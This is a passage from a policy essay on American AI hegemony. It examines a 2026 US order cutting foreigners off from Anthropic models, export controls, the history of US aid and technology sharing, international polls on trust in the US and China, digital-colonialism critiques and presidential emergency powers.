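The draft's ban on double membership has a reasonable defense. The United States can hardly share sensitive chip technology with a government that might pass it on, and NATO would not admit a member of a Russian military alliance. But a government can join two AI organizations without leaking secrets to either, and Washington could punish leaks directly. The ban also keeps China's network small, which makes it less useful to everyone, just as a rival to SWIFT with a tenth of the banks would be of little use.

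Officials may have softened the text before sending it, or never sent it, so it is better evidence of what some of them wanted than of what the United States did. If they enforced such a rule, partners would lose the protection of having a second supplier.

### What limits the power

Foreign customers can leave if Washington closes a chokepoint too often. Suppose American models are worth 100 a year to a country, the best substitute is worth 70, and a sudden cutoff would do 300 in damage. The country does better with the American models as long as the yearly chance of a cutoff is below 10 percent. The June order presumably raised many governments' estimate of that chance, and Canada's prime minister was among those who said so. But if a larger American lead reduced the substitute's relative value to 20, the country would accept a risk of almost 27 percent, so the possibility of losing customers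 restrains Washington less as its lead grows.

China has gone furthest in building them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had dropped from 95 percent to zero, partly because Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. Huawei still produces only a small fraction as much computing power as Nvidia. The controls have done both sides considerable harm and have so far kept China short of chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, which may be true over a decade but matter little over the next two years.

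A rival's chokepoint restrains Washington more than complaints do. China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, and in October 2025 it announced controls that would reach foreign products containing tiny amounts of them. The controls closely resembled the American rule on foreign-made chips. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend for a year both those controls and a new American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. S&P Global notes that by mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had added nobody to its export blacklist since that October, its longest pause since 2008. The truce is the most likely reason. This is a limit in the strict sense because China could retaliate if the United States ignored it, but few other countries have anything as valuable to withhold.

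### Why Washington backed down in June

The quick reversal seems to have resulted mostly from commercial and political pressure. Nearly 80 security experts and executives asked for it, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Britain and other allies lobbied for exemptions, and Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, was preparing to go public. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the order also undercut the administration's own program for selling American AI abroad. Trump spoke of "tremendous liability" after meeting Amodei at the G7, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*.

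Commercial pressure can still be a limit if it would stop a government that wanted to continue. The events of June don't show that it would, because the government got much of what it had asked for. Anthropic blocked the technique and accepted closer supervision, while the government gave up no powers and made no promises to foreigners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Personal relations also mattered. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive helped to repair them in several conversations with the commerce secretary, but a foreign user such as a hospital in Leeds does not have that kind of access.

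Foreign users were also lucky that Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. The order therefore shut out Americans as well, who can put pressure on the government through votes, lawsuits and calls to their senators. A company that can check nationality could obey the next such order without cutting off Americans, and much of the domestic pressure that helped end the June ban would be absent.

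## Sharing benefits, from the Marshall Plan to COVID vaccines

The power to cut foreigners off would matter less if other countries could rely on the United States to share. Since 1945 it has paid for much of Western Europe's recovery, opened GPS, a military navigation system, to everyone, and bought medicine that kept millions of people with HIV alive. It has also held on to scarce vaccines and closed its main aid agency. Amodei's coalition is supposed to help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries, and these cases are the best guide to whether an American government would do so.

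### The Marshall Plan

Between 1948 and 1952, the United States provided about $13.3 billion to sixteen countries, nearly all in Western Europe. More than 90 percent of it was grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*. Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan*, estimates that the aid cost the United States a little over 1 percent of its output a year and equaled about 2 percent of the recipients' output. One percent of American output today is more than $300 billion a year.

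Fear of communism was the main reason for spending so much. Communist parties were strong in France and Italy, and Crafts thinks Congress would never have approved the Marshall Plan without the Cold War. Congress voted a few weeks after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The plan also suited American business, since recipients spent about 70 percent of the aid dollars in the United States and half the goods had to travel on American ships. But the United States had provided roughly $11 billion in European relief, two-thirds of it as loans, between July 1945 and the end of 1947, when the Cold War was only beginning.

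The money itself did less than people often suppose. Crafts cites an estimate that it added about 0.3 percentage points a year to the recipients' growth, which would make their economies about 1 percent larger after three years. In 1993 the economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen concluded that the aid had worked mainly by changing economic policy, and had done little to speed growth by financing investment or relieving shortages. Each government had to match its grants in its own currency, and could spend those matching funds only with American approval. It also signed a treaty promising sound finances and freer trade. The aid made those promises easier to keep, because a government could stop inflation with smaller cuts to living standards. Crafts agrees that these indirect effects probably mattered more, though they are hard to measure, and most of Europe might have freed its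 trade a few years later anyway.

The conditions on Marshall Plan aid gave Washington limited control. It withheld aid from Greece in 1950, but it did not seriously try to stop Britain from nationalizing industries, and it had to release French and Italian funds because it wanted those countries' moderate governments to survive. The Soviet threat therefore made the United States generous and gave the recipients some bargaining power, which they would not have had against a hegemon without a rival.

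### Atoms for Peace and GPS

The 1946 law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research stayed in force until 1954, when Congress loosened it to allow the exports Eisenhower had proposed in Atoms for Peace. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so secrecy protected much less. The United States had offered to share nuclear technology during its monopoly, in the Baruch Plan, but it began doing so on a large scale only after the monopoly ended.

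American agencies and companies supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The recipients promised not to use them for weapons and accepted inspections, at first by Americans and later by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The program cost the United States little and gave many countries trained physicists and medical isotopes.

It also spread some of the knowledge needed to build a bomb. The United States supplied heavy water for a Canadian-built reactor in India on the condition that it be used peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in a 2009 article that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs. Most recipients never built a bomb, though, and the inspections gave other governments some warning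 about those that might.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) was easier to share. The American military built it for its own forces at great expense, but a satellite signal can serve a billion receivers as cheaply as one. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised to let civilian aircraft use the system once it was working. The government eventually offered it free to everyone, but deliberately degraded the civilian signal so that a position could be off by 100 meters. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal this way.

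Clinton made his decision when the United States had no equal, so fear of a rival is a poor explanation. Sharing the better signal cost almost nothing, and American companies wanted to sell receivers. But the United States kept the ability to jam the signal in a given region, and the Pentagon at first objected to Europe's plan for its own system, Galileo. Europe and China built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on the American military.

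### PEPFAR and the end of USAID

In 2003 President George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which pays for HIV drugs, testing and prevention, mostly in Africa. No rival power was competing to do the same. Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists both supported the program, and generic drugs had cut the price of a year's treatment from more than $10,000 to a few hundred dollars. Congress attached conditions, including a requirement until 2008 that a third of the prevention money promote abstinence. PEPFAR had cost more than $100 billion by 2024, or about 0.03 percent of American output over the period.

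The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives. Modelers estimate how many people would have died without the program and subtract the number who did die. The result depends on how much treatment other donors and African governments would have provided if PEPFAR had not existed. In 2012, Eran Bendavid and colleagues instead compared adult deaths in African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its early work with adult deaths in other African countries. They estimated that it prevented about 740,000 deaths in nine countries between 2004 and 2008. The total number of lives saved is uncertain but almost certainly in the millions.

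The US Agency for International Development (USAID) carried out much of PEPFAR's work. The Trump administration canceled 83 percent of the agency's programs in early 2025 and closed it on July 1. According to Michigan Public's *Study* (2025), officials said the agency had "little to show since the end of the Cold War". Their wording suggests that aid lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, although by 2025 the United States had a new rival in China.

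The best-known estimate of the consequences is about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million. It comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, published in *The Lancet*. They compared death rates with USAID spending per person in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021, adjusting for income, sanitation and other influences, and found death rates 15 percent lower where spending was high. To project deaths, they assumed that the agency's funding would fall by 83 percent in 2025 and to zero from 2026 to 2030.

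Funding has not fallen to zero. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* (Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues, 2026), by partly the same team, puts total American aid in 2026 at 58.5 percent below its 2023 level. The statistical model is doubtful too. Its estimate is that USAID prevented 92 million deaths in 21 years. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calculates that this would be 58 percent of the deaths avoided worldwide through lower age-adjusted mortality. That is hard to believe of one agency, and the estimate probably includes some of what local governments and other donors did.

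The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, instead multiplied the amount cut by an estimate of lives saved per dollar. Based on actual spending, it estimated 500,000 to 1 million deaths for 2025, compared with 1.8 million for that year in the *Lancet* projection. The center found that American health spending had fallen by $3.1 billion since 2024, but *Financing the transition* reports a cut of more than $9 billion. At the center's rate of $3,457 per life, the larger cut would imply about 2.6 million deaths.

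The worst outcome for HIV has not happened so far. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* projected 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths by 2030 if all American funding stopped and nobody replaced it. International HIV aid fell by 18 percent in 2025, but UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 32.1 million people are on treatment and that AIDS deaths are still falling. Deaths might have fallen faster without the cuts. The most likely toll from all the aid cuts is hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, though the center warns that the US government no longer publishes the data needed to check this.

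### Who got the COVID vaccines

In early 2021, every COVID vaccine dose sent abroad meant a longer wait for someone at home. The US government had bought hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Its contracts, and a law that lets it put its own orders first, gave Americans first claim on doses made in American factories. In March it lent about 4 million AstraZeneca doses to Mexico and Canada, but US regulators had not approved that vaccine. Almost no other doses left the country until later that spring, when supply was overtaking American demand.

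COVAX, an international program meant to distribute vaccines fairly, planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered about 900 million. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and COVAX's main supplier was in India, which stopped most exports that spring during a severe wave of infections. The United States promised COVAX $4 billion in February and later pledged more than 1.1 billion doses to other countries. It eventually delivered about 690 million, more than any other donor. Many of those doses arrived after the worst of the shortage, and by 2022 some countries were receiving more than they could use.

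Poorer countries had also asked for permission to make their own vaccines. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the World Trade Organization suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration surprised the drug companies in May 2021 by supporting a waiver for vaccines, while the EU, Britain and Switzerland resisted. In June 2022 WTO members agreed to a much narrower measure that made it easier for developing countries to export vaccines produced without the patent holder's consent. No country is known to have used it. Even a full waiver might not have changed much quickly, because making the newest vaccines also required know-how that no government forced companies to share.

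The EU was more willing than the United States to export vaccines while its own people were waiting for them. By late March 2021, it had allowed the export of about 77 million doses, mostly to other rich countries that had paid for them, though Italy blocked one shipment to Australia. India exported about 66 million before it stopped. China supplied well over a billion doses, most of them for sale, and its vaccines were generally less effective than the main American ones. It could export early because few people in China were catching the virus. The United States was the least willing of the four to share vaccines while they were scarce, but the most generous once they were plentiful.

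Rivalry can lead a country to undermine its rival's aid as well as to give more of its own. Competition with China did not make Washington export its vaccines sooner. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had instead run a secret social media campaign to make Filipinos distrust the Chinese vaccine, at a time when they had few alternatives.

### Cost, rivalry and surplus

| Case | Sacrifice for Americans | Rival competing for influence? | Result |
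|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan | Over 1 percent of output a year | Yes | Large grants for about four years |
| Atoms for Peace | Small | Yes | Wide sharing, with inspections |
| Better GPS signal, 2000 | Almost none | No | Free to everyone |
| PEPFAR, from 2003 | About 0.03 percent of output | No | Treatment for millions |
| COVID vaccines, early 2021 | Large, because doses were scarce | Yes | Almost no exports |
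| COVID vaccines, later | Small, because doses were plentiful | Yes | About 690 million doses given |
| USAID, 2025 | Small | Yes | Closed |

How much Americans had to give up explains these results better than whether the United States had a rival. The United States shared in most cases where Americans had to give up little, with or without a rival. The Marshall Plan is the only case in the table where the United States shared despite a large sacrifice, and Congress probably would not have funded it without the Soviet threat. The table contains only famous cases, so it cannot establish a general law, but it suggests that a hegemon with no rival would share mainly what it could easily spare.

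The closure of USAID does not fit this pattern, because the agency cost little and China was competing for influence in many of the same countries. Few American voters organize to defend foreign aid, and the people it helps cannot vote in American elections. In 2023 the United States gave more aid than any other country, but Cavalcanti and colleagues note that this was 0.24 percent of its national income, which ranked 25th of 30 donors.

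Some gifts are also much harder to take back than others. Steel mills built with Marshall Plan money kept running after the plan ended, and training given to a physicist can't be taken back. By contrast, patients on HIV drugs need a new supply every few months, so the people PEPFAR treated depended on every later president and Congress to keep funding it.

### Offers to share AI

Selling or giving other countries access to AI models meets most of the conditions for sharing. Serving another customer costs little when computing power is plentiful, and American companies gain from it, as farmers and shipping lines did from the Marshall Plan. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) points out that markets have already spread some consumer AI products worldwide. The United States also has a rival in China. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) reported that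 Beijing offered free AI to developing countries while the G7 was discussing which "trusted partners" should get American models.

The most capable models are more like nuclear reactors than GPS signals, because a foreign government could use them for cyberattacks as well as medicine, so Washington is likely to share them with conditions or hold them back. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses sharing AI resources as a way to attract countries to safety agreements. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounce nuclear weapons. Members of an AI agreement could leave if the United States stopped sharing, but that threat, like the threat of losing customers, would weaken as the American lead grew.

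Computing power is the part of AI most like a vaccine in early 2021. As long as chips are scarce, each one in a Nairobi data center is one that an American company cannot use, and the record suggests that Americans would come first. Other countries' prospects would improve if chips became plentiful. But a country that received old chips from a surplus might, like the late recipients of vaccines, get them too late to benefit most.

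Money would be more flexible but also easier to cut. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global AI fund, which UN planners in 2025 expected to start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Even $3 billion is about 1 percent of what a year of the Marshall Plan would cost if scaled to today's economy. The United States could easily afford that, but political support would be much harder to secure. An American official told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI, and a UN-run fund would have as few American defenders as USAID did.

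*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) questions whether sharing should be a gift. It argues that the country hosting a leading AI company has no sole claim to the profits, because those profits may also depend on workers, data, minerals and research from many other countries. Its options include internationally governed funds, and taxes collected where the income arises. Such a tax would be more dependable than charity because the government receiving the money would collect it itself. But a dominant United States could still resist the tax. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

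An AI hegemon might also give more aid simply because it was richer. If AI made the American economy ten times larger and the country still gave 0.24 percent of its income, its aid would rise from more than $55 billion a year to more than $550 billion. But the percentage can fall. Barreix Sibils and colleagues estimate that American aid has dropped by more than half since 2023, while the American economy has kept growing.

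## What allies and the Global South expect from American AI

A hegemony is benevolent only if it leaves other countries better off by their own standards, so the views of people in those countries matter. Recent polls show that opinion of the United States has fallen steeply in most of the countries surveyed. Opinion of AI is more favorable, especially outside the West.

### Trust in the United States, the EU and China

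Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how much people trust various governments to regulate AI effectively, based on interviews in early 2025 with about 28,000 people in 24 countries, plus a sample of Americans. In the median country, 53 percent had some or a lot of trust in the European Union, 37 percent in the United States and 27 percent in China.

Trust varied widely between countries around these medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI, while most Europeans did not. Kenyans and Nigerians were also more likely than not to trust China, but only 7 percent of Japanese did. I doubt many respondents had AI policy in mind. In Turkey, for example, 57 percent of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those who disliked it.

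General opinion of the United States has since become much worse. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) tracks opinion in the same 20 countries over four years.

| Median share with a favorable view | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |

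In the full 2026 survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, the United States was ahead of China in only six. Four of the six (India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea) are near China, while Canadians and Mexicans, who live next to the United States, now prefer China. But people don't always prefer the more distant power. Pakistan, Malaysia and Thailand are also near China, and all three prefer it by wide margins.

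Other answers bear more directly on benevolence. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026) found in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* that the share of Canadians calling the United States a reliable partner fell from 83 percent in 2022 to 35 percent. The share of Germans who thought it considered other countries' interests fell from 60 percent in 2023 to 23 percent, lower than in any Pew survey from 2002 to 2007, around the time of the Iraq War. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 percent said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 percent for China. The United States kept its lead over China on one question, respect for its own citizens' freedoms.

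Pew asked about AI regulation again in 2026. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 percent trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the EU. These figures don't show a reversal since 2025, because the places the article names, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, were not in the earlier survey.

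A June 2026 Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries had different results. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most respondents thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but that China trailed on trust. The results evidently depend on which countries pollsters survey and what they ask.

Pew finished its favorability interviews on May 13, a month before Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, so the figures cannot reflect the ban. Most of the interviews did take place after the war with Iran began. Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* shows that views of the country increasingly track views of its president, so they could recover under a new one, but a government planning a data center has to think further ahead than that.

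### Canada, Europe and the middle powers

Two days after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it an example of what can happen when countries rely too heavily on a few models. He said, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but added that it would be wrong to ignore the lesson (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*).

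Carney had reached that conclusion before the ban, which gave him a good example to support his existing policy. ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) describes a Canadian strategy released on June 4, eight days before the ban. The strategy promised a public supercomputer and Canadian-owned capabilities "whenever possible"; Canada would fill the gaps by buying from trusted allies or on the open market. It also proposed that like-minded democracies pool their researchers, computing power and government purchasing.

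Europe had also started earlier. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it has since enlarged the plan. By comparison, Amazon alone spent more than $100 billion on capital projects in 2025. The gigafactories would probably also run mostly on Nvidia chips. Washington could not easily switch off chips already installed in Europe, but it could refuse to license the next shipment, so owning the data centers would give Europe time to respond to a cutoff more than it would give it independence.

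European models face a similar problem. France has Mistral, a serious commercial lab, and Swiss universities released Apertus, a model with openly documented training data, in September 2025. Mistral's models and Apertus can do a lot of office work, but none of them has matched the best American models.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power (a country with considerable wealth and influence, but far less than a superpower) can match the United States or China in AI alone, but that together these countries can preserve real technological choice. They could plausibly share the cost. If a competitive model cost $20 billion a year (an invented figure), ten countries could pay $2 billion each. But each would want the data center on its own soil, and each would gain if the others paid. Europe solved this problem with Airbus, but Airbus didn't deliver more airliners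 than Boeing until 2003, 33 years after its founding, and an AI coalition probably has much less time.

A less ambitious coalition could aim for a backup that keeps hospitals and tax offices running during a cutoff. In the earlier example, a country facing 300 in damage from a sudden cutoff would accept a yearly risk of up to 10 percent. If a backup reduced the damage to 100, it would accept up to 30 percent. Allied plans that look hostile to American companies could therefore make allies more willing to keep buying from them, though Washington would lose some leverage.

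### Membership in both blocs

Countries with no prospect of building a leading model have to decide whose technology to accept. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes how Kazakhstan tried to accept both American and Chinese technology. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Three weeks later, in Shanghai, he made Kazakhstan a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and it received a record $2.8 billion in direct investment from China in 2025.

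"Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. But hedging is getting harder. The State Department told the Associated Press that a country cannot be a trusted Pax Silica partner while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" lets officials decide which countries to punish. The statement is better evidence that the US government wants partners to choose than the August letter on the same subject, which was only a draft.

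Kyle Chan of Brookings calls countries like Kazakhstan "swing countries" and thinks the competition gives them power. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity to bargain with. A poor country with neither will find it harder to interest both sides.

### What critics mean by digital colonialism

Some scholars call this relationship digital colonialism because they think "influence" and "dependence" are too mild, though they disagree about what makes it colonial. Several of their claims can be measured, and it helps to check those before debating the term.

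In *Digital Colonialism* (2019), a study of South Africa, the sociologist Michael Kwet argued that American companies own and control the software, hardware and network connections that other countries' economies run on, which lets them collect rent, watch users and set the rules. He compared this to colonial railways, which carried raw materials to the ports. His claim about ownership is largely right. In 2025 the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found that only about 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the centers that other organizations use for AI work.

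In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that imported AI systems are often poorly suited to African problems and crowd out local products.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies take people's data and treat human life as a free raw material, much as colonists treated land. They include people in rich countries in this argument and regard China as another center of the same system. The loss is hard to measure because, unlike a farmer whose land is taken, a person whose messages a company copies still has them. The person loses privacy, bargaining power and perhaps some income.

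In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac asked who designs AI systems and on whom companies test them. Mohamed, who is from South Africa, and Isaac both worked at DeepMind. The paper cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in the United States and Britain. Poor design can also raise prices for some users. In 2023 the Nigerian computer scientist Orevaoghene Ahia and colleagues showed that commercial models split text in some languages into several times as many pieces as English. Customers pay by the piece, so speakers of those languages paid more for the same content. The problem was at least partly fixable. OpenAI's 2024 redesign cut a sample of Gujarati from 145 pieces to 33.

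The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) focuses on labor and natural resources. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay their employer $12.50. The employer said the fee also covered its other costs. Hao's book overstated a planned Google data center's water use relative to a Chilean town's by a factor of about a thousand because of a unit error. The writer Andy Masley found the error, and Hao corrected it.

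Most of the concrete claims hold up, with exceptions, but no measurement can settle the comparison with empire. European empires conquered territory, governed without consent and forced people to work. Couldry and Mejias argue that the continuity with colonialism lies in the taking of resources rather than the violence, but the violence was much of what made colonialism so terrible. It seems more useful to ask whether a country gains from American AI and whether it could refuse the technology without serious harm.

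### How well the replies work

Users do benefit from American digital services, including AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, asked nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries how much they would need to be paid to give up services such as search and maps. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), they found that the benefits were larger, relative to income, in poorer countries. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, six weeks of after-school lessons with a Microsoft chatbot raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. In a 2025 study that OpenAI helped run at 15 Nairobi clinics, clinicians using an OpenAI-based assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors.

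But gains do not refute the critics. The economist Dave Donaldson found that when a railway reached a district of British India, it raised real farm income there by about 16 percent. Indians were better off with the railways but still had no say in who ruled them. Such gains therefore don't invalidate Kwet's comparison, though the comparison also shows that foreign-owned infrastructure can be very good for its users.

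Governments can refuse American technology companies. In 2016, India effectively banned Facebook's Free Basics, which offered free access to a few selected websites. Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a company co-founded by Sam Altman that gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data. After a Chilean court partly reversed the permit for a Google data center, Google said it would redesign the center to use less water. None of these countries suffered serious retaliation.

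Governments can refuse a company more easily than they can refuse Washington. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement that ruled out digital taxes discriminating against American companies. It consented to the terms, but under the threat of American tariffs.

The critics' case also applies to China. Le Monde reported in 2018 that the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent its data to Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied. Zimbabwe agreed in 2018 to a facial recognition project that would give the Chinese company CloudWalk images of Zimbabweans to help its software recognize people with darker skin. The South African legal scholar Willem Gravett has called China's digital role in Africa neo-colonial. If he is right, replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones would not end the dependence, but having both might reduce it.

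Many people in the countries that critics call colonies also like the technology. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys by the polling company Ipsos and others, found that Southeast Asian countries were the most optimistic about AI, while North America and Europe were more skeptical. More than six in ten people in developing countries told the UN Development Programme that they trusted AI to serve society (The Star, *Study: Trust in AI strongest in China, low-income nations*, 2025). The Indian-born anthropologist Payal Arora argues in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) that Western critics wrongly assume everyone shares their pessimism.

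Anyone who claims to speak for the Global South should take the answers to the Ipsos poll seriously. But people can like AI without wanting Americans to control it. Ipsos also polls online, so in countries such as India its respondents are more urban and educated than the population. Optimism about AI doesn't show who will benefit most, and 51 percent of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Pew Research Center.

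### When the option to leave restrains Washington

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway, which served its customers badly and did not improve even though they could send their peanuts by truck instead. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers did not force its managers to improve service. The customers who left were also the ones who would have complained most effectively.

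American AI companies need to keep their customers, and competition has already changed what they do. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Anyone can download and run them, and no president can take back the copies that people abroad have downloaded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said one reason for the release was that the world would otherwise build mostly on Chinese open models.

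Chinese models are a real alternative to American ones. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI program based a new Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, having previously used Meta's Llama. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. If a country gets benefits worth 100 from an American model and 70 from a Chinese one, American companies and officials together can demand at most 30 in prices and political concessions, plus whatever switching would cost. If the Chinese model is worth only 20, that limit rises to 80 plus the switching cost.

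This limits the terms on which the United States can sell AI much more than it limits the rest of American policy. A country cannot stop an American war by changing chatbots. Even the limit on terms would weaken or disappear under several conditions:

- American models pull far ahead. A downloaded model keeps working, but it would be a poor substitute for one that does a whole ministry's work.
- Chinese labs stop publishing their best models. Alibaba already kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed.
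- Countries cannot get enough chips to run the models they download.
- Washington punishes countries for using Chinese systems, which would go further than the State Department's warning about rival initiatives.
- American companies no longer need foreign customers, because automation at home or government contracts bring in enough money. They would then be in much the same position as the Nigerian railway.

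## Presidential and emergency powers

If foreign customers and governments cannot restrain the US government, American institutions have to. The president is the hardest to restrain because he can sign an order in an afternoon, while Congress and the courts usually need weeks or months to respond. American law also gives him many extra powers once he declares an emergency, and he decides whether there is one.

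### How a declaration works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring emergency powers under control. Under the act, a president signs a national emergency declaration and names the powers he means to use, but the act does not define an emergency. *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, lists 137 statutory powers that a president can use after declaring a national emergency. Another 13 require a declaration by Congress, which brings the total to the often-quoted 150.

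Some of these powers are trivial, such as one that lets the government use Fort McHenry, a historic site in Baltimore, for military purposes. But another lets the president suspend the rules on chemical and biological weapons, including the ban on testing them on people. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 powers with no meaningful condition beyond an emergency declaration.

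An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents usually do. The oldest one still in effect, over Iranian government property, dates from November 1979.

Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional. The president can now veto a measure to end an emergency, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every senator votes, 34 are enough to sustain the veto and keep the emergency going. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the measure and Congress could not override him. Congress did end the COVID emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature.

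The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list, had 91 entries in June 2026.

| President | Declarations | Per year in office |
|---|---|---|
| Carter | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reagan | 6 | 0.8 |
| George H. W. Bush | 5 | 1.3 |
| Clinton | 17 | 2.1 |
| George W. Bush | 14 | 1.8 |
| Obama | 12 | 1.5 |
| Trump, first term | 13 | 3.3 |
| Biden | 11 | 2.8 |
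| Trump, second term to June 2026 | 11 | 7.7 |

The renewal dates on the list show at least 47 emergencies still in force, and the status of a few others is unclear.

These totals overstate how common emergency rule was, because most of the declarations only started a sanctions program. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze foreigners' property and block transactions with them, but only after declaring an emergency. Clinton declared the most emergencies mainly because he used sanctions often.

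More importantly, presidents have changed what they use emergencies for. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues that Trump's border wall emergency was the first under the 1976 act whose express purpose was to get around Congress in a policy dispute. Biden then used the COVID emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. On the first day of his second term, Trump declared an energy emergency. Diamond points out that the administration was trying to block wind farms at the same time, which is inconsistent with trying to relieve an energy shortage.

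### How security threats enlarged the presidency

In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling arms to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Congress had authorized President Roosevelt to impose the ban, so the case was fairly easy. But Justice George Sutherland added that the president is the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, and government lawyers have quoted him ever since.

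The Court was much less generous to President Truman, who seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, it ruled against him 6–3 less than two months later, and he gave the mills back. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its strongest.
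2. When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its weakest.

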